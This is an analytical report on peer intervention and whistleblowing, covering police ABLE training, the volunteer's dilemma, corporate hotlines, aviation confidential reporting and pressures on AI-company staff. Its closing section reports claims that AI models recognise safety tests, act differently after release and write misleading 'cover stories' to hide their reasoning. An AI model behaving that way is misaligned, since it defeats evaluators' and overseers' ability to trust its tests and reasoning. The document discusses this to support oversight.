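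Officers take an eight-hour class and a two-hour refresher every year. Two instructors, who have completed a 20-hour course, teach each class of about 25 people. Georgetown Law recommends mixing ranks so that officers can practise correcting a superior.

Officers learn three ways to step in, known as the three D's: direct, distract and delegate. An officer might intervene directly by putting a hand on a colleague's shoulder or telling him to stop. To distract him, the officer might say that the sergeant wants to see him. To delegate, the officer asks someone else to help. If a colleague shows signs of trauma, for example, the officer might ask that colleague's friend to help.

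Officers also learn a sequence for dealing with someone of higher rank, called PACT (probe, alert, challenge, take action), which airlines and the military use. A junior officer might first ask a question, then point out the danger, then object openly, and physically intervene only if all that fails. Robert Besco, a retired airline pilot, proposed a similar method for co-pilots in 1995, citing 16 crashes in which junior crew members had detected serious problems with the captain's performance.

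In the 2024 refresher, officers watch a video of a traffic stop in which an officer argues with a driver, slaps the car window and reaches inside to unlock the door. His partner walks round the car and takes over. The class discusses what the partner noticed, why he decided to act and what else he could have done. Two officers then role-play a field training officer and a rookie. The training officer is sick of drivers talking back and does not want the rookie to embarrass him in front of the driver. The rookie must get him away from the driver without embarrassing him or becoming the next target of his anger. Afterwards, both describe how it felt.

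Georgetown Law's *ABLE Program Standards* also require agencies to do more than hold classes. The police chief, the mayor or equivalent, and two independent community groups must each write a letter supporting the agency's application. The agency must appoint a coordinator, regularly promote the programme and offer staff affordable access to mental health professionals. It must also adopt a strong policy against retaliation, including ostracism, and investigate every apparent case. As in New Orleans, it must recognise a successful intervention as a potential mitigating factor. Some departments go further. The Baltimore Police Department, for example, considers interventions in performance evaluations and promotions.

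Unlike the original EPIC, ABLE requires agencies to investigate every apparent failure to intervene. Georgetown says that ABLE is not a disciplinary programme, but an officer under investigation may see it as one. The requirement could also discourage reporting, because an officer who watched a beating without acting would risk investigation by describing it later.

Georgetown has limited means of enforcing these standards. It asks agencies for evidence of compliance but does not certify them. If an agency stops complying, Georgetown removes its name from the ABLE website, takes back the materials and tells the community groups that vouched for the agency.

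### Stepping in without reporting

ABLE leaves an agency's reporting rules unchanged. Officers must still report the same kinds of incidents as before the agency joined, but they have no new duty to report that they stepped in. A senior official in the Washington, D.C., police told the COPS Office that officers need not report a successful intervention if nothing improper happened. He had seen body-camera footage of interventions that prevented incidents officers would have had to report.

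The case for this arrangement is that officers will step in more readily if doing so does not get a colleague into trouble. Most already support a duty to intervene. In a national survey of more than 8,000 officers that Aronie and Lopez cite, 84% said officers should have to step in when a colleague is about to use unnecessary force. Telling a partner to walk away does not break the code of silence, and it may save his job. If every intervention led to a report naming the partner, officers would probably hesitate, and a man with an officer kneeling on his neck could die during the delay.

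But the agency may never learn that anyone had to step in. Suppose that within a few weeks, three officers each talk the same sergeant out of hitting a suspect. All three have done well, and none has anything to report, because no suspect was hit. Soon afterward, the sergeant patrols with a recruit who is too frightened to speak up. Nobody has warned the recruit's supervisors, because nobody above the three officers knew about the earlier incidents.

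ABLE's role play shows the value of a record. The rookie knows that his training officer has a temper partly because the department has written the officer up before for unprofessional conduct. Yet the rookie's instructions list avoiding a "reportable incident" as one of his motives. If every earlier partner had managed to avoid one, there would have been no write-up for the rookie to learn from.

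Sometimes it is too late to step in. Law360's *Growing Movement Teaches Cops To Confront Misconduct* describes an ABLE scenario in which an officer discovers a colleague has left his use of force out of an arrest report. The colleague refuses to correct it because he does not want to do the paperwork. If persuasion fails, the officer must choose between reporting him and keeping quiet, the dilemma EPIC's designers hoped to spare people.

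Departments can recover some of the lost information without making officers inform on each other. New Orleans planned to look for interventions on body-camera footage, count the disciplinary cases in which an intervention was treated as mitigation, and survey officers about interventions in general terms. These methods could show roughly how often officers step in and what usually goes wrong. An anonymous survey would not identify the sergeant, so a department that relies on one gives up some ability to deal with dangerous individuals in order to make officers more willing to intervene. That may be worthwhile in policing, but the evidence that officers do intervene more is weak.

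### Does the training change attitudes?

The largest test was in New Jersey, which required all its officers to take ABLE and ICAT, a separate course in calming tense encounters. By April 2023, 29,474 officers, or 94.6%, had completed ABLE. In *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey*, Isaza, Motz and colleagues (2025) surveyed officers immediately before the class (15,142 replies) and immediately after it (12,623 replies). About 88% were satisfied with the class, and more than 86% felt confident using each skill it taught.

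Attitudes moved slightly in the intended direction. In an article in the journal *Policing*, the same researchers report that average answers on five-point scales rose from 4.1 to 4.2 for views about misconduct, from 3.9 to 4.0 for attitudes to stepping in, and from 4.0 to 4.1 for how likely officers thought colleagues in their agency were to intervene. With so many replies, even changes this small are statistically significant. Officers may have repeated what they had just heard in eight hours of training, and there was no untrained group for comparison. Scores were already high at the start, which left limited room for improvement.

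In Baltimore, 2,029 officers completed EPIC training and 1,753 gave usable answers to a survey afterwards. The Police Foundation's *Do something. Do the right thing* reports that 82% of respondents said the training made them more likely to intervene. Most were confident about intervening with peers (86%) and supervisors (79%), but only about two-thirds felt confident dealing with a supervisor who turned up hung over. These figures show what officers thought of the course and of themselves. Nobody surveyed them beforehand, so the figures cannot measure how much those views changed.

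### Do officers intervene more often?

Isaza and colleagues also asked officers how many of nine activities they had done over the previous three months. They repeated the question in five counties one and two years after training.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Average number of activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15,142 | 53% | 1.83 |
| One year after | 593 | 8.2% | 1.46 |
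| Two years after | 213 | 2.9% | 1.87 |

The figure fell in the first year and then returned to about its starting level, but this doesn't prove that the training failed. So few officers answered the later surveys that they may differ greatly from those who answered the first. An unusually large share of them did not work on patrol, where they would have had more occasion to step in. The nine activities include taking a calming breath on duty, which is not really an intervention. Officers would also have had less reason to intervene if their colleagues were behaving better.

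Other answers suggest that officers seldom used what they had learned. Only about 10% of officers after one year and 15% after two said they had applied ABLE strategies in the previous 60 days. Nearly half said their supervisor reinforced the training at most once a month.

In a study of a single urban department, 81% of officers said they had intervened with another officer at least once, according to VCU, the university where the researcher William Pelfrey works. Before the training in New Jersey, 30% of officers said they had stepped in to prevent a colleague's mistake during the past three months. These questions differ too much for a fair comparison, and the number of officers who have ever intervened is weak evidence about the effect of a class.

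### Do officers use less force?

The second report of *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey* (Corsaro, Isaza and colleagues, 2025) analysed the state's use-of-force records from 2018 to 2024. Agencies completed the training at different times, so the researchers could look for a change as each agency became trained. They found no consistent reduction in use of force, injuries or complaints.

According to the National Policing Institute's *Changes in Police Use of Force Following Statewide Reform Efforts*, statewide force reports rose by about 9.5% between 2021 and 2024, but arrests and serious offences also rose. Among agencies that already had a low risk of injuring people when using force, those that followed the peer intervention requirements more closely had fewer such injuries. This is weak support for the training because the association was limited to the agencies that least needed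 to improve.

The New Jersey evaluation could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nearly three-quarters of agencies used force so rarely that the researchers would have struggled to detect a change. The state also switched to a new reporting system in 2020 and revised its rules on force at the end of 2021. Isaza, McManus and Marston found through interviews that agencies delivered the training inconsistently. Because officers took ABLE and ICAT during the same period, the researchers could not easily have attributed any effect on force to ABLE alone.

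The evaluation of EPIC in Baltimore also found no effect. The Police Foundation's *Do Something. Do The Right Thing, Part II* (2022) applied a time-series model to monthly figures from January 2017 to December 2021 to estimate whether complaints, uses of force or referrals for early help departed from their existing trends after training began in November 2020. Uses of force continued to fall, but no faster than before. Complaints had started rising in the spring of 2020, and the training did not reverse the increase.

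The researchers adjusted for arrests, staffing, Covid cases and the period after Floyd's murder, but with no comparison city they could not tell what would have happened in Baltimore without EPIC. They also counted every month from November 2020 as a trained month, although officers took the course between then and April 2021, which would dilute any effect in the first few months. The result was not favourable, even though the Police Foundation, now the National Policing Institute, had some stake in a favourable one because it was also helping the department to implement EPIC.

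Georgetown University is running a randomised trial that could settle more of these questions. Researchers assign clusters of officers, instead of individuals, to receive ABLE or not, then compare their force records, complaint records and survey answers. Clusters matter because a trained officer can restrain an untrained partner, which would make the two groups look alike if they patrolled together. Georgetown lists the trial as in progress and has not announced results. It acknowledges that there is still little rigorous evidence that ABLE changes behaviour, although hundreds of agencies already use it.

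### What the New Orleans record shows

Georgetown Law cites New Orleans as evidence that active bystander training works, relying on testimony from the police department's officers and leaders. Excessive force declined there after EPIC began, but the department was also carrying out a 492-paragraph consent decree and introducing new rules on force, better training, a force review board and body cameras. Aronie and Lopez accept that any of these could have contributed, but still conclude that EPIC "is working".

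The department's record cannot show whether EPIC reduced the use of force, because other reforms were under way across the department at the same time. To isolate EPIC's effect, the department would have needed to train some districts earlier than others and compare them. The record does show that a department with a long history of abuse could get officers who were suspicious of the programme to help design it, and could train more than 70% of its officers within about two years. Supervisors also heard more stories of officers stepping in, but officers who had just learned a name for such events would be more likely to mention them.

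### An illustration: stepping in at a launch review

The following example is imaginary and does not describe any company's practice. It continues the story of the engineer whose teammate copied last month's test result. She has spoken to him, and he has promised to run the test after the launch. On Wednesday, she and seven others meet to approve Thursday's launch, and a slide lists the model as having passed its biological-weapons test. The vice-president in charge asks whether anyone has concerns.

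The others are checking that every test has a result, much as the police trainees were concentrating on their traffic stop. The slide does not show which version each result came from, so they are unlikely to notice the problem. A developer could make it easier to notice by printing the version beside each result and asking one reviewer to look only for what is missing.

The engineer sees that her seven colleagues look calm and wonders whether she is overreacting. If she asks whether everyone is comfortable with the testing, they will probably all nod. Staub's experiment suggests that she should name the problem and assign a task. She could give any colleague with private doubts something to do by saying, "This result is from last month's model. I'll run the test tonight. Could you check the other results?"

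If the vice-president resists, she could follow PACT. She asks which version the test covered, points out that the old result does not show what the new model can do, and then says launching would break the company's safety framework. If he still insists, she takes action by withholding her approval. This is hard to do for the first time when a real launch is at stake, so the company would have staff rehearse it, with real executives playing his part. Distraction can calm an angry policeman, but it would help little here, and postponing the meeting by a day would be more useful.

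The company would promise to punish retaliation and would count a good intervention in the engineer's favour at her next review. It would also treat her teammate leniently if he accepted the correction before launch, since engineers may stay quiet if they expect a colleague to be punished harshly, as police officers seem to.

The company should depart from ABLE by recording what happened. The engineer has until Thursday to step in, whereas an officer may have only seconds to stop a punch, and the review produces a written record anyway. The company could record that the team reran a test because the first result came from an older model, without naming anyone. If four of the next ten reviews contain similar entries, whoever sets the schedule can see that teams need more time. Colleagues may still guess who copied the result, and some engineers will keep quiet to spare a friend. But a developer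 launches far fewer models than a police force makes traffic stops, so it has few near misses to learn from and should record the ones it has.

If the vice-president launches the model without the engineer's approval, stepping in has failed. She then has to decide whether to report him, and if she does, she has seven witnesses to her objection.

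## How employees in other workplaces decide whether to report

An engineer whose vice-president launched a model over her objection has to decide whether to report him. Researchers who study whistleblowing outside the police usually divide such a decision into four questions: is it wrong, is it my job to act, will anything change, and what will happen to me if I report it? One discouraging answer can be enough to keep a person quiet.

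She can say that the launch was wrong, because the safety framework requires the test. Deciding whether to report it is harder. Seven colleagues heard her object, and any of them could report it instead. The vice-president's boss may have wanted the launch too, and the vice-president may have a say in her next promotion.

These questions apply to reports made inside a company as much as to leaks to the press. According to *The Sound of Silence*, from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, perhaps the most common definition of whistleblowing is the one Janet Near and Marcia Miceli proposed in 1985. It covers current or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act. Telling a manager can therefore count as whistleblowing, even if the practice is legal.

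### Intending to report and reporting

In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, totaling 18,781 people, to find which features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlate with reporting. In some samples the measure was whether people said they would report, and in others it was whether they had.

The features examined were better predictors of whether people intended to report than of whether they actually did. Police surveys have the same problem. Questionnaires rarely capture the circumstances of a real decision, such as a mortgage, a particular boss and incomplete evidence.

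To the researchers' surprise, people who were closer to the wrongdoer were more willing to report. Under a code of silence, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps people know more about what a close colleague has done and so feel more certain about reporting it. But the result concerns intentions, so it is weak evidence that people actually report their friends.

Researchers are still uncertain how far employees' stated intentions to report wrongdoing differ from what they actually do. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) points out that many whistleblowing studies repeat this concern without testing it, and that researchers had made little progress on it since 2005.

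Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that the circumstances of a case may best predict whether an employer retaliates. If so, a company cannot blame retaliation on difficult personalities and has to look at how it runs the workplace.

### When several people know

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the question "is it my job?" as a game in which several people want something done that any one of them could do at some loss to themselves. Suppose N employees see the same problem. If at least one reports it, they all gain a benefit b, but anyone who reports loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody reports it, nobody gains anything.

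An employee who was the only witness would report, since b is larger than c. With two or more witnesses, each would prefer that someone else report. If all were certain to stay silent, any one of them would do better by reporting, and if all were certain to report, any one could safely leave it to the others. So if they all behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to report with a probability p that makes reporting and silence equally attractive.

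Reporting yields b − c for certain. Silence yields b if at least one of the other N − 1 witnesses reports, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)], and so p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that nobody reports is (1 − p)^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows this probability when the cost of reporting (c) is one-fifth of the benefit (b) and when it is four-fifths.

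| Witnesses | Each reports (cost 20% of benefit) | Nobody reports (cost 20%) | Nobody reports (cost 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 76% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 78% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% | 80% |

Adding witnesses makes silence more likely, but its probability never rises above c/b, the ratio of the cost of reporting to its benefit. The cost of reporting matters much more. With ten witnesses, cutting the cost from 80% to 20% of the benefit reduces the chance of silence from 78% to 17%, a larger drop than cutting the number of witnesses from ten to two would produce.

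The outcome is also poor for the witnesses. Each gains b − c on average, the same as if they had simply reported, so being able to leave it to others doesn't benefit them. Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational witness should do only in a version of the game where people can talk freely and could therefore agree on who will report.

#### What breaks the model

The formula assumes that the witnesses all have the same things to gain and lose, that they decide separately and at the same time, that each knows about the problem and how many others know, and that one report is enough. It also assumes that nobody takes satisfaction in being the one who acts. Few workplaces meet all these conditions.

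According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm the prediction that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but typically not the prediction that larger groups fail more often.

One likely reason is that some people want to do the job themselves. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put people in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one member a $10 bonus. Anyone with a bonus could volunteer to give up $1 or, in other sessions, $4, so that the remaining member got a payment too. The group needed only one volunteer, and only the first paid. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, whereas someone who merely wanted the job done would wait until the last.

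If 15% of employees are like this, the chance that none of them witnesses a problem is about 20% with ten witnesses and under 1% with thirty, so more witnesses would make silence less likely. But even the keenest volunteers were less willing when the price rose. When the experimenters named the donors publicly, raising the price from $1 to $4 cut the share of these volunteers from 36% to 19%, and an employee who reports a vice-president risks losing much more than $4.

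Unequal costs also help keep people in larger groups from leaving action to others. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students in Zurich play a game in which a thief could take 50 units of money from each of two or five victims. Any victim could pay to get everyone's money back. When all victims had to pay 25 units, each was less likely to act in a group of five than in a group of two. In another version, one victim could pay 25 units, while the others had to pay 35. The groups came to rely on the victim who could pay less, without discussing it. At first these victims acted less often in groups of five, but with practice the difference disappeared.

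A company can create such a difference on purpose by making one person responsible for reporting certain problems and protecting that person's job. If one reviewer at each launch had to record every missing test, the other seven would know whose task it was. The arrangement fails if that reviewer has something to hide.

A single report may also not be enough, because a manager can dismiss it as a personal quarrel. If that happens, the problem remains, and a second witness who stayed silent hasn't benefited from the first one's report. The eight people at the launch review could agree in five minutes to sign a joint report. But whoever suggested it would first have to ask the other seven if they were willing, and one of them might tell the vice-president.

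### Whether a report changes anything

American law has required public companies to run an internal reporting system since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but these systems do not always work. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) tested the hotlines of nearly 250 firms by contacting them with four different inquiries about alleged misconduct. A fifth of the firms had obstacles such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. Firms that regulators had recently punished and firms likely to have weak internal controls were more likely to discourage callers from staying anonymous.

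The best data on what people report come from NAVEX Global, a company that runs hotlines for other firms. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. Harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters made up 54.9% of the reports, business integrity 15.7%, misuse of company assets 11.8% and workplace safety 8.1%. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which the law originally required the systems.

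Stubben and Welch found that the firms with the most reports went on to face fewer fines and lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. If reports mainly reflected misconduct, these firms should have faced more. A rise in reports therefore does not necessarily mean that misconduct is rising.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which summarises an earlier draft of the study, compares firms whose use of their internal reporting systems differed by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms. The firms with heavier use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more complaints to regulators.

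Reports may prevent lawsuits by alerting managers to problems while they are still easy to fix. But good management could also explain both more reports and fewer lawsuits, by encouraging staff to report and keeping the firm out of court. Firms with weaker corporate governance used their reporting systems less, which fits the second explanation. The study is therefore stronger evidence against treating reports as a bad sign than for the claim that hotlines prevent lawsuits. An AI developer that rewards managers for low numbers of safety reports gives them a reason to discourage reporting.

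*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, starts from the observation that companies usually punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly. In such a company, a hotline may give the false impression that people are following the rules, even if employees use it often.

People also hold back because they did not see the problem themselves. In 2018, a disclaimer for American intelligence staff warned that the inspector general could not pass on a complaint based on second-hand knowledge, though the wording later changed. Yet *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) found that managers in the NAVEX data were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. One possible reason is that many first-hand reports rest on one person's word against another's, while a problem known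 second-hand has often left other evidence. So an employee who hears from a friend that a team copied its test results may have something worth reporting.

Reports to the government can also change how firms behave. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) used American government records of whistleblower cases. After an allegation, firms misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than comparable firms, and the difference lasted at least two years.

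### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Hotline data show little about why people report or what happens to them afterwards. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines both questions using 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each one, Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing.

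Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. Because people have good reason to claim noble motives, the researchers compared several accounts of each case and looked at what else the person stood to gain. Many whistleblowers had mixed motives. At least a third bore a grudge, and 27% had some prospect of money. A company that dismisses a report because the person who made it bears a grudge could easily be dismissing a true report.

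Employees commonly faced three barriers to reporting: fear of retaliation (at least 43%), social pressure (at least 47%) and doubt that anyone would act (at least 40%). The true figures could be much higher because the sources lacked this information for many cases.

Half the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, and the other half went straight to an outsider. At least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Other research also finds that people turn to more independent recipients as earlier attempts fail. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

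Of the 30 whistleblowers, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped the careers of 17–30%. Only four sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.

These figures exaggerate the risk to an ordinary employee, possibly by a lot, because a dismissal or a death threat helps make a case famous, while a report that a manager quietly acts on never reaches a list of famous whistleblowers. The sample therefore also understates how often internal reports succeed and how often people stay anonymous. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only well-known, successful cases, and tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who kept quiet.

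The famous cases still help explain what potential whistleblowers fear, because employees hear about them too. An engineer who has read about several ruined careers may expect the same for herself, even if most people who use her company's hotline face nothing worse than an awkward meeting. Her employer could correct that impression only by treating whistleblowers well and then publishing what happened to them.

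### Paying people to report

In the volunteer's dilemma, a reward lowers the cost of reporting only for the person who reports. With ten witnesses and a cost equal to 20% of the benefit, an expected payment of half the cost reduces the chance that nobody reports from 17% to 8%. If the expected payment exceeds the cost, each witness is better off reporting, regardless of what the others do.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known scheme for paying whistleblowers. It gives them 10–30% of the penalty that results from their information. According to Beri and Baker, the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, but this total does not show how many of the cases would have been discovered without the payments.

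Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report. The 30 cases are less informative about this because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Money could have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud.

Critics object that rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do harm mainly when they succeed, because a firm that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. But investigators need staff to reject false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics of the programme say a team of only 30 to 50 has to sort the tips.

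Another objection is that payment may crowd out moral motives. Someone who would have reported out of duty may come to see reporting as a transaction, or fear that colleagues will see it that way. The experimental evidence conflicts. A study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers is somewhat reassuring. All of them had filed lawsuits that could pay them 15–25% of the money recovered, but the reasons they gave most often were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported stress-related health problems, which suggests that the money was hard-earned.

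Rewards from a regulator may also lead employees to report to it instead of to their company. Stubben and Welch found that accounting reports became a smaller share of internal reports after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced payments for reporting to the authorities. This is weak evidence, because the share could also fall if other kinds of report increased. If the payments did cause the drop, some companies lost the chance to correct an error before it became a regulatory case.

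For AI, Beri and Baker recommend paying a larger percentage of the penalty than the SEC does, because staff at top developers may be giving up extremely lucrative careers. They say the reward must stay below the penalty, because otherwise an employee and employer could break the law together, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the difference. Such a scheme also pays nothing when there is no penalty. If launching the model on an old test result broke the company's own rules but no law, the engineer would get no reward, however dangerous the model was.

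### Confidential reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning anyone else, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

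The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, wanted to collect reports of near misses. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Its analysts are mostly pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, many of them retired, and NASA does not let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

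Anyone involved in aviation can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip with the reporter's name and the date as a receipt, and destroys the original report. If the report describes a hazard, the analysts alert whoever can fix it, but NASA cannot order a repair. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather.

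The immunity has two parts, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude by mistake and reports it. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report and may not use it, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. But the FAA could still learn of the mistake from another source. It may then find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

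- She did not break the rule deliberately.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA does not protect reports of accidents and crimes, and passes them to the authorities with the names still attached. These limits address a serious objection to immunity, that it lets people escape punishment by confessing. A pilot who deliberately flies too low can still be punished after filing a report, but the report itself can't be used as evidence against him unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

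By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. Under 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The system also contributed to the rule that bars pilots from non-essential tasks and talk during critical phases of flight. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

NASA, like Stubben and Welch, treats a large number of reports as good news. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* quotes the agency on a surge in reports in 2023. But reports had fallen from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. Much of the surge therefore probably came from the return of flying, and the number of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many flights there were.

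NASA also removes the names of other people in the report, which is important for peer reporting because a co-pilot can describe a captain's mistake without getting him punished. That should matter to anyone who, like many police officers, keeps quiet because they fear the penalty will be too harsh. But it also prevents NASA from warning an airline about a particular captain. In a similar system for AI developers, the engineer could safely report that her team had relied on an old test result to launch a model. An analyst who received the same story from four companies could alert all of them to the pressure on their testing schedules, but could not tell any of them which vice-president to watch.

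## What discourages reporting inside AI companies

Employees of AI developers often have to guess what they risk by reporting a problem, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA can look up the conditions the FAA publishes. Contracts and money are the best-documented pressures against reporting, because a dispute at OpenAI in May 2024 made evidence of both public. The evidence for other pressures is weaker, and some of it is very thin.

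### Exit contracts and equity

OpenAI pays its staff partly in company equity that vests in stages, which means employees earn the right to keep each portion by staying until a set date. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who reported that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging it existed broke it. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested.

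Employers often offer departing staff extra money for a promise of silence, but OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to make that promise. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to the NZ Herald. TIME gives a figure of about $2 million.

OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's first report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, leaked documents then showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but it makes the threat hard to dismiss as a junior lawyer's mistake.

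On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork. According to NBC Los Angeles, it released former staff from the clause unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that a majority of past employees were released, so some remained bound.

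OpenAI's own admissions leave little doubt about its non-disparagement terms. Their effect is much harder to measure, because people who had signed could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that the company had kept hundreds of former employees from criticising it, and notes that few publicly confirmed their release. Some of those who did not confirm it may have had nothing critical to say.

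The clause applied to people who had left, and many current employees did not know about it, so it would have done little to stop an engineer from going to her manager. It mainly discouraged external reports by former staff, who know what happens inside the company and no longer have to fear dismissal.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to forbid criticism over risks or punish it by withholding vested equity. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI had by then largely conceded the point about equity, but the other requests went well beyond the contracts employees sign when they leave.

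#### What dismissal before a vesting date costs

Dismissal can be expensive for an employee even without an unusual contract clause, because employees normally lose any equity that has not yet vested. Suppose the engineer who objected at the launch review joined with shares worth $2.4 million, which vest over four years. No shares vest until her first anniversary, when a quarter of the total vests, followed by a sixteenth of the total every three months. The amounts are invented, but technology companies commonly use a schedule like this. The table assumes a constant share price.

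| Month of dismissal | Already vested | Lost | Extra she would keep by staying until the next vesting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $0 | $2.4 million | $600,000, one month later |
| 13 | $600,000 | $1.8 million | $150,000, two months later |
| 35 | $1.65 million | $750,000 | $150,000, one month later |

The "lost" column exaggerates the harm, because she would have had to keep working for those shares and could probably find another well-paid job. But a rising share price can make her old pay hard to match. If the price has tripled by month 13, her unvested shares are worth $5.4 million. Suppose a rival immediately hires her and grants her $2.4 million of its own shares on the same schedule. After 35 months, when her old grant would have fully vested, she would have received $1.65 million from the new one, leaving her $3.75 million worse off, assuming neither company's share price changed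 again.

Equity can do damage by delaying a report, even when an employee fully intends to make it. For example, an employee in her 11th month might be able to protect $600,000 in equity by waiting four weeks to report a concern about a launch scheduled for Thursday. Her report would then come after the launch.

Vested shares can also worry people who have left the company but cannot sell them yet. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" his locked-up equity, which made up a huge proportion of his net worth. He suspected that most of his former colleagues did not dwell on theirs. Shares can create pressure even if the employer makes no threat. A safety report that delays an important launch may reduce the value of the shares owned by the engineer who files it and all her teammates.

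Staff at these companies can lose a great deal by speaking out. No public evidence shows how many have kept quiet for that reason, and Kokotajlo's refusal shows that even a very large sum does not always keep someone quiet.

### Concerns that break no rule

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the risks the letter's signatories feared were not yet illegal. This weakens the signatories' legal protection and makes it harder for an employee to decide whether there is anything to report.

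An engineer may suspect that a model passed a safety test only because it recognised the test. David Robinson, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, warned in an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic* that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently after release. Even if a teammate reads the reasoning that the model wrote out during the test and finds nothing suspicious, the engineer could still be right. People who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story".

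The teammate has broken no rule, and the engineer cannot prove him wrong. If she goes to a compliance office, she will seem to be accusing him of misconduct when her complaint is that he is too easily reassured, so she may well decide to say nothing more.

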